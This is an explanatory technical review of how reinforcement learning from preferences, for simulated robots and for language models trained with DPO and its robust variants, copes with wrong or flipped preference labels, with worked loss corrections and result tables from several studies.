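On average, the unaltered human labels were as useful as the true reward for the first three methods. SARA's average barely changes until 40% of the labels are flipped, while the other methods' averages drop at 20%. Part of this stability comes from the recordings. On one Walker dataset that includes expert behaviour, every method scores about 109 with up to 20% of the labels flipped.

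A learned reward can also differ from the hand-written one and still train a good agent. On a Hopper dataset with expert behaviour, the reward from Preference Transformer had a step-by-step correlation of −0.09 with the hand-written reward. The agent trained on the learned reward scored 89.6, compared with 80.8 for the agent trained on the hand-written one.

### What the six teachers capture

| What people do | Closest simulated teacher | Main difference |
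|---|---|---|
| Slip occasionally | Mistake | People's slips may not fall evenly on all pairs |
| Split their votes on unclear pairs | Stoc | Stoc's doubt depends on the scale of the reward |
| Call similar clips equal | Equal | People compare what they can see, not the reward |
| Answer "cannot tell" | Skip | Skip declines only when both clips earn little |
| Pursue a goal of their own | None | The same reward produces the answers and the grade |
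| Allow for what the agent can do | None | The answers ignore the agent's past behaviour |

The Equal teacher has the best support. In the Atari game Q\*bert, Ibarz and colleagues found that human answers didn't capture small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but the learned reward still followed the score over longer stretches. The Walker study fits the Skip teacher in one respect: the first round, when movements were mostly aimless, had as many "cannot tell" majorities as any later round. None of these studies tested whether people give extra weight to the end of a clip, as the Myopic teacher does.

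No teacher in B-Pref becomes less accurate just because the agent improves. Stoc's error rate can rise during training if the clips become more alike, but the crowd's growing agreement suggests that this didn't happen in the Walker study. A teacher designed to get worse over time would resemble people only on the walking task, if at all.

### Can simulated teachers still rank algorithms?

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that simulated teachers remain suitable for developing algorithms and for ablations, which remove one component at a time to see what it contributes. This is reasonable, because researchers can compare two algorithms without knowing their exact returns with human teachers, as long as the one that does better with simulated teachers also does better with people. But the Walker study used only one learning algorithm, so it couldn't test whether algorithms rank the same way with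 both kinds of teacher. Metcalf and colleagues also warn that conclusions drawn from the oracle may not hold for people after the last round of feedback, the stage that determines the finished agent.

In the students' backflip test, RIME beat PEBBLE with real beginners, as it had with simulated label flips, but the test covered only one task and five people. Rajaram and colleagues report less reassuring results for ADT, which discards the answers that a reward model fits worst. ADT raised Preference Transformer's average by 4.3 points when 20% of the labels were flipped, but lowered it by 1.4 points on unaltered human labels, though neither difference is clearly larger than chance. Still, a filter built to catch random flips has little to remove from labels whose errors follow a consistent human standard, so a test with added flips could overstate how much the filter helps with real raters.

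## How is robustness to wrong labels measured for language models?

A simulated robot's reward follows from its position and speed, but no formula gives the quality of a summary or a piece of advice. Researchers who train language models on preferences therefore have no ground-truth return to report. They use three substitutes:

- Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a reference answer. The judge is usually another language model.
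- A reward-model score is the rating that a separately trained reward model gives the answers.
- Held-out accuracy is the share of unused preference pairs that the trained model ranks in the same order as their labels.

Most of these tests use direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the language model's own probabilities serve as the reward:

implicit reward = β · ln( π(answer | prompt) / π_ref(answer | prompt) )

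Here π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a constant. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and minimises the usual cross-entropy loss. Each label makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, so a wrong label pushes the model towards the worse answer. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, so an early mistake can't affect which pairs come later, although it can for a robot trained with PEBBLE.

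Accuracy and win rate don't always improve together. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a DPO variant. The version with the higher held-out accuracy wrote the weaker answers. A model can get better at ranking nearly equal answers while getting worse at ranking clearly unequal ones, which can make its own answers worse.

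### Errors already in the data

Preference labels for text come from people or other models, and nobody knows exactly how often these labels are wrong. Agreement between raters gives a rough idea. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) lists published agreement rates of 76% for summaries and 73% for answers to general instructions. If every question had a right answer and two raters erred independently at the same rate e, they would agree on a share (1 − e)² + e² of the pairs. At 73% agreement, each rater would be wrong 16% of the time.

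Much of the evidence on wrong labels concerns HH, a collection of dialogues from the AI company Anthropic in which people chose the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compared its labels with the rankings of eight reward models. Of the labels, 37% matched the rankings of all eight models, 19% matched those of one to three, and 7% matched none.

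Three people then judged 40 pairs from each level of agreement. They also disagreed with many of the labels that no reward model supported, and Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of these cases to plain mislabelling. In one case, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The chosen answer suggested board games again, and the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Clear mistakes in this group make up less than 5% of the whole collection. Many of the other disputed pairs have no right label, for example because both answers are harmful.

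Automatic methods give higher estimates. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable labelling errors. Cleanlab flagged 39% of the HH pairs but only 3.6% of those in HelpSteer, another human-labelled collection. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the 25% of HH labels that conflicted with its own model's predictions. DPO then produced a model with a higher win rate, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

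Some of the errors are systematic. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), people re-labelled HH pairs without seeing the original labels, some of which turned out to favour long or flattering answers. Individual raters are also inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that the typical rater in two other collections sometimes gave clearly different scores on similar prompts.

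Errors that an experimenter adds come on top of the existing ones. If 25% of the labels are already wrong, flipping a random 20% of all labels raises the error rate to 35%:

0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35

If 25% of a dataset's labels are already wrong, a test that randomly flips between 0% and 40% of all labels covers error rates from 25% to 45%. The held-out labels have the same problem. If a random 25% of them are wrong, a perfect model scores 75%, and a true difference of 10 points between two models is measured as 5.

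*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* flipped preference labels to look for errors already in the data. The predictions of reward models trained on HH became uncertain at a lower share of flipped labels than those of models trained on some other datasets. This may mean that HH already had more errors, but its paired answers are also more alike, which could have the same effect.

### Flips that make a simulated teacher more human

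Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) added label flips in *AlpacaFarm* for a different reason. They wanted a cheap simulation of human feedback for developing training methods, and found that a simulated teacher with too few errors gave misleading results.

The starting model was LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. For another 10,000 instructions, a simulated teacher compared two of the model's answers. The teacher was a pool of 13 annotators built from GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older OpenAI model Davinci003, with different prompts and examples. During training, the program also flipped 25% of the teacher's choices by replacing half of them with coin tosses, which are wrong half the time on average. The language models therefore had to judge only half of the pairs.

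The experiments looked for overoptimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. One way to optimise harder is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the user sees the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger n brings better answers to choose from, but also more chances to pick one that the reward model overrates.

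With human feedback, win rates rose at first and then fell as optimisation continued. Feedback from the pool with flips produced the same pattern. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied the feedback, win rates did not fall, so a researcher would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. With GPT-4 feedback, choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than PPO, although PPO had the higher win rate with human feedback, at 55% to 51%.

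| Teacher | Disagreement with its own majority | Overoptimisation |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.35 | Yes |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 0.10 | No |
| 13 annotators | 0.26 | No |
| 13 annotators, 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes |

The middle column gives the share of answers that contradict the majority of three others from the same source. Dubois and colleagues also added label flips to the single GPT-4 prompt. Overoptimisation seemed to appear there too, but more weakly than with the full pool. The flips therefore mattered more than the variety of annotators.

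Dubois and colleagues compared flip rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%. They chose 25%, which is not a measured human error rate, because it was the lowest rate that caused overoptimisation. With the flips, the simulated teacher was also less consistent than people.

The simulation ranked methods well, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human results across all the systems tested, or 0.94 without models from other developers, such as GPT-4. But realistic feedback does not necessarily train a better model. In human evaluations against Davinci003, the PPO model trained on the noisy pool won 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model it started from. PPO reached 50% when trained with the single GPT-4 prompt and 55% with human feedback.

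These are small models from 2023, but the result suggests that a win rate measured at a single stopping point can miss the damage from a teacher's errors. Two teachers can look equally good after a short training run and differ only when optimisation goes further.

### Correcting for a known error rate

If flips are random and the learner knows their rate, it can use a loss in which they cancel out on average. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, call this method robust DPO, or rDPO. Let L be the DPO loss on a pair with the correct label and L′ the loss with the label reversed. The learner doesn't know whether a given label is correct, but it can calculate the loss both ways. The goal is to find weights a and b for which the following sum equals L on average:

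a · (loss with the label as given) + b · (loss with the label reversed)

With probability 1 − ε the label is correct and the sum is a · L + b · L′. With probability ε the label is wrong and the sum is a · L′ + b · L. The average is

[(1 − ε) · a + ε · b] · L + [ε · a + (1 − ε) · b] · L′

The first bracket has to be 1 and the second 0, which gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε). The corrected loss is therefore

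[(1 − ε) · (loss as given) − ε · (loss reversed)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the model puts the better answer ahead by 1, so L is 0.31 and L′ is 1.31. At ε = 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2. The corrected loss is −1.69 if the label is correct and 3.31 if it is wrong. The average is 0.6 × (−1.69) + 0.4 × 3.31 = 0.31, which equals the loss without flips.

The correction makes individual losses vary more. L and L′ differ by 1 in this example, but the two corrected values differ by 5, which is 1/(1 − 2ε). This difference grows without limit as ε approaches 0.5. At 0.5, correct and reversed labels are equally common, and no choice of a and b works. The correction doesn't restore the information lost to flipped labels, so rDPO still needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs.

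In practice nobody knows ε, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. To see what a wrong guess does, let ε̂ be the assumed rate. The average corrected loss becomes

L + r · (L′ − L), where r = (ε − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂)

If the true rate is 30% and the learner assumes 20%, r is 0.17. The average loss is then the same as that of ordinary DPO on data with 17% flips, so the low estimate removes nearly half of the effect of the wrong labels and leaves the rest uncorrected. If the learner assumes 40%, r is −0.5. L′ − L is the gap that the model predicts between the two answers, so a negative r encourages extreme confidence by rewarding the model for widening that gap without limit.

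Even with the right ε, the correction works only on average. On any single pair, the corrected loss keeps falling as the model becomes more confident in the given label, even if that label is wrong. A model flexible enough to fit every pair separately could therefore learn the flipped labels with great confidence. The proofs avoid this by assuming limits on the model's parameters.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested rDPO by training GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward was known, because a sentiment classifier supplied both the labels and the final score. With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO scored 0.99 out of 1 after 1,000 steps, as good as DPO on clean data. On the same flipped labels, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and a version with label smoothing scored 0.83. These conditions suited the method, because the flips were uniform and the researchers had removed pairs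 with nearly equal scores.

### What flip-rate sweeps find

The usual test swaps the chosen and rejected answers in a set share of the training pairs and trains a new model at each rate. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, ran an early version of this test on summaries and dialogues. To avoid existing label errors, they treated a large reward model's judgments as correct. They used it to label pairs of answers from a smaller language model, then used it again to check whether training had improved that model's answers. This is B-Pref's design with a learned reward in place of a hand-written one, so the results show how well the smaller model learned the reward model's preferences, not whether people would like the answers.

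Up to an error rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat its starting point more than half the time. The type of error made no significant difference, whether the flips were uniform, fell mostly on close pairs or came from random mistakes in the reward scores. For each type, Gao and colleagues adjusted the settings until the error rate reached the target, which avoids the dependence on reward scale that affects B-Pref's Stoc teacher.

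Later studies made the flips depend on the content. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) used a randomly initialised model to score each pair on features such as the length of the answers and how predictable their wording was. They flipped the labels of the highest-scoring pairs, adjusting the model to reach the desired share of flips. Their method, FA-DPO, estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. The table gives held-out accuracy and win rate, both in percent, for the small model Pythia-1B. For the win rate, DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

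| Data and flips | DPO, accuracy | DPO, win rate | rDPO, accuracy | rDPO, win rate | FA-DPO, accuracy | FA-DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 68.2 | 67.0 | 70.1 | 65.6 | 73.1 | 66.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% | 58.6 | 56.4 | 61.7 | 54.9 | 69.8 | 66.9 |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9 | 64.4 | 47.7 | 57.8 | 70.8 | 69.8 |
| HH-Golden, 0% | 98.9 | 87.0 | 96.8 | 77.3 | 99.6 | 88.7 |
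| HH-Golden, 20% | 83.5 | 30.0 | 87.8 | 53.6 | 98.1 | 82.9 |
| HH-Golden, 40% | 58.6 | 26.9 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 98.8 | 78.6 |

DPO can look robust by accuracy and fragile by win rate, or the reverse, so a study that reported only one of these measures could have reached either conclusion. On UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of the labels reduced DPO's accuracy almost to chance but barely lowered its win rate. On HH-Golden, a version of HH whose chosen answers are better, flipping 10% left the accuracy at 93.5% but lowered the win rate from 87% to 34%.

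On both datasets, rDPO's corrected loss raised accuracy over DPO at flip rates of 10% to 30% but lowered it at 40%. rDPO assumes that all pairs have the same error rate, which wasn't true in this test. FA-DPO was much more robust, partly because it used answer length to detect flipped labels, and the flips had been assigned partly by answer length. FA-DPO also did best at a 40% flip rate with the larger models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

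For UltraFeedback, the drop from the 0% row to the 20% row mixes the effect of the flips with that of a different training set. Xu and colleagues removed pairs with similar scores before the tests with flips, which left about 42,000 of 61,000 training pairs, but the models in the 0% row trained on the full set.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, tested a more cautious loss. Their method, DPO-PRO, assumes that the true preference may differ somewhat from the recorded one and prepares for the worst case within that range. It generally penalises confident predictions most when the recorded preference is close to 50:50. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained model's answers with the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, and the win rates in percent were:

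| Method | α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8 | 36.2 | 27.0 |
| DrDPO, an earlier cautious method | 44.9 | 38.8 | 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, three settings | 40.3–43.2 | 33.3–35.2 | 28.0–29.0 |

DPO-PRO scored below both other methods at the two lower noise levels and above them at the highest, so by this measure its cautious training helped only when the labels were very noisy. Kim and colleagues write that it scored highest at every noise level on their reward-model measures, but their published values for those measures place it below both other methods at α = 0.3.

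The labels in this test are probabilities, and the noise level α is how much each one is mixed with its opposite. At α = 0.3, a 90% preference becomes 66%, so every pair still favours the right answer, but at α = 0.6 it becomes 42%, and every pair favours the wrong one. In an ordinary test with 30% flips, a random 30% of the pairs have a completely wrong label.

In a second task, a language model wrote reward functions for a public health programme. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without label noise to 63.9% at α = 0.3. It is hard to see why worse labels would help so much, and the rise may reflect variation between training runs.

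### The choice of opponent

A win rate also depends on which answers the model's output is compared with. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, used a DPO model's answers for comparison. Their method estimates during training whether each label is correct, flipped or closer to a tie, and accordingly follows the label, reverses it or discourages a strong preference. The estimates are informative but far from perfect. With 20% of the labels flipped, the average weight for "flipped" was 0.47 on the flipped pairs and 0.20 on the rest.

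One test compared each method with the DPO model trained on unflipped data, using the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. PLC-DPO's win rate was 66.9% with 5% of labels flipped, 65.6% with 10%, 71.3% with 20% and 61.9% with 30%. ROPO, the next best method, scored between 55% and 65%, while all the others had fallen below 40% by the 30% flip rate. PLC-DPO's peak at 20% is probably due to chance, since its result on Vicuna had a standard deviation of 7 points across three training seeds in a separate test.

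In another test, the opponent was a DPO model trained on the same flipped data. On the Nectar dataset, PLC-DPO's average win rate rose from 50.0% without flips to 72.3% with 30% flips, and ROPO's rose from 25.9% to 69.3%. The opponent was probably getting worse, so these increases don't necessarily mean that either method got better. This win rate measures how much a method improves on DPO when both are trained on the same bad labels, but not how much of its own performance the method keeps.

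Retention is also misleading for win rates, because a model that ties with its opponent scores 50%, not 0%. If the win rate falls from 60% to 55%, retention is 0.92, although the model has lost half its lead.

The paper's widest comparison covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, all without added label flips. PLC-DPO had the highest mean win rate, 60.5%, and its lowest win rate was 41.2%. A method called γ-PO had the highest minimum, 42.5%, but its mean was only 49.7%. PLC-DPO's high mean comes from UltraFeedback and HH-Golden, and it was about level with DPO on the other two datasets. A baseline labelled rDPO had the second-highest mean, 55.5%, but the paper cites a method for controlling answer length under that name, so this may not be Chowdhury and colleagues' corrected loss.

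### Ties, skips and short-sighted judgement

Most tests on language models simulate errors only by flipping labels. Gao and colleagues left out three of B-Pref's teachers, Equal, Skip and Myopic, because they considered them unrealistic for text. They argue that annotation projects usually don't allow ties, and that people don't usually judge a text by its last part.

Two answers may be equally good even when labellers aren't allowed to call a tie. AlpacaFarm's labellers could say that an answer was only slightly better, and did so for about 18% of pairs, but the training data recorded these as ordinary preferences. Cho and colleagues examined pairs from MultiPref, which has several human judgements per pair, and for about 12% of them most raters called a tie.

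Cho and colleagues tested ties by replacing up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs whose answers had exactly equal scores. PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5%, though part of the rise may again come from the DPO model getting worse. These ties also differ from the Equal teacher's, because standard DPO data have no label for a tie, so one of the two equal answers is still labeled as chosen.

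None of these sweeps includes skipped answers or short-sighted judgement. Deliberate label flips by an attacker are a separate problem because an attacker can choose the labels that do the most damage.

For text, a preference for length may be a more realistic flaw to simulate than short-sightedness. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time and the answer with a list 69% of the time. The label flips used by Xu and colleagues depend partly on length, but they don't simulate this preference because the formula ignores which answer is longer. It uses the average length of the two answers and the size of the difference in length.
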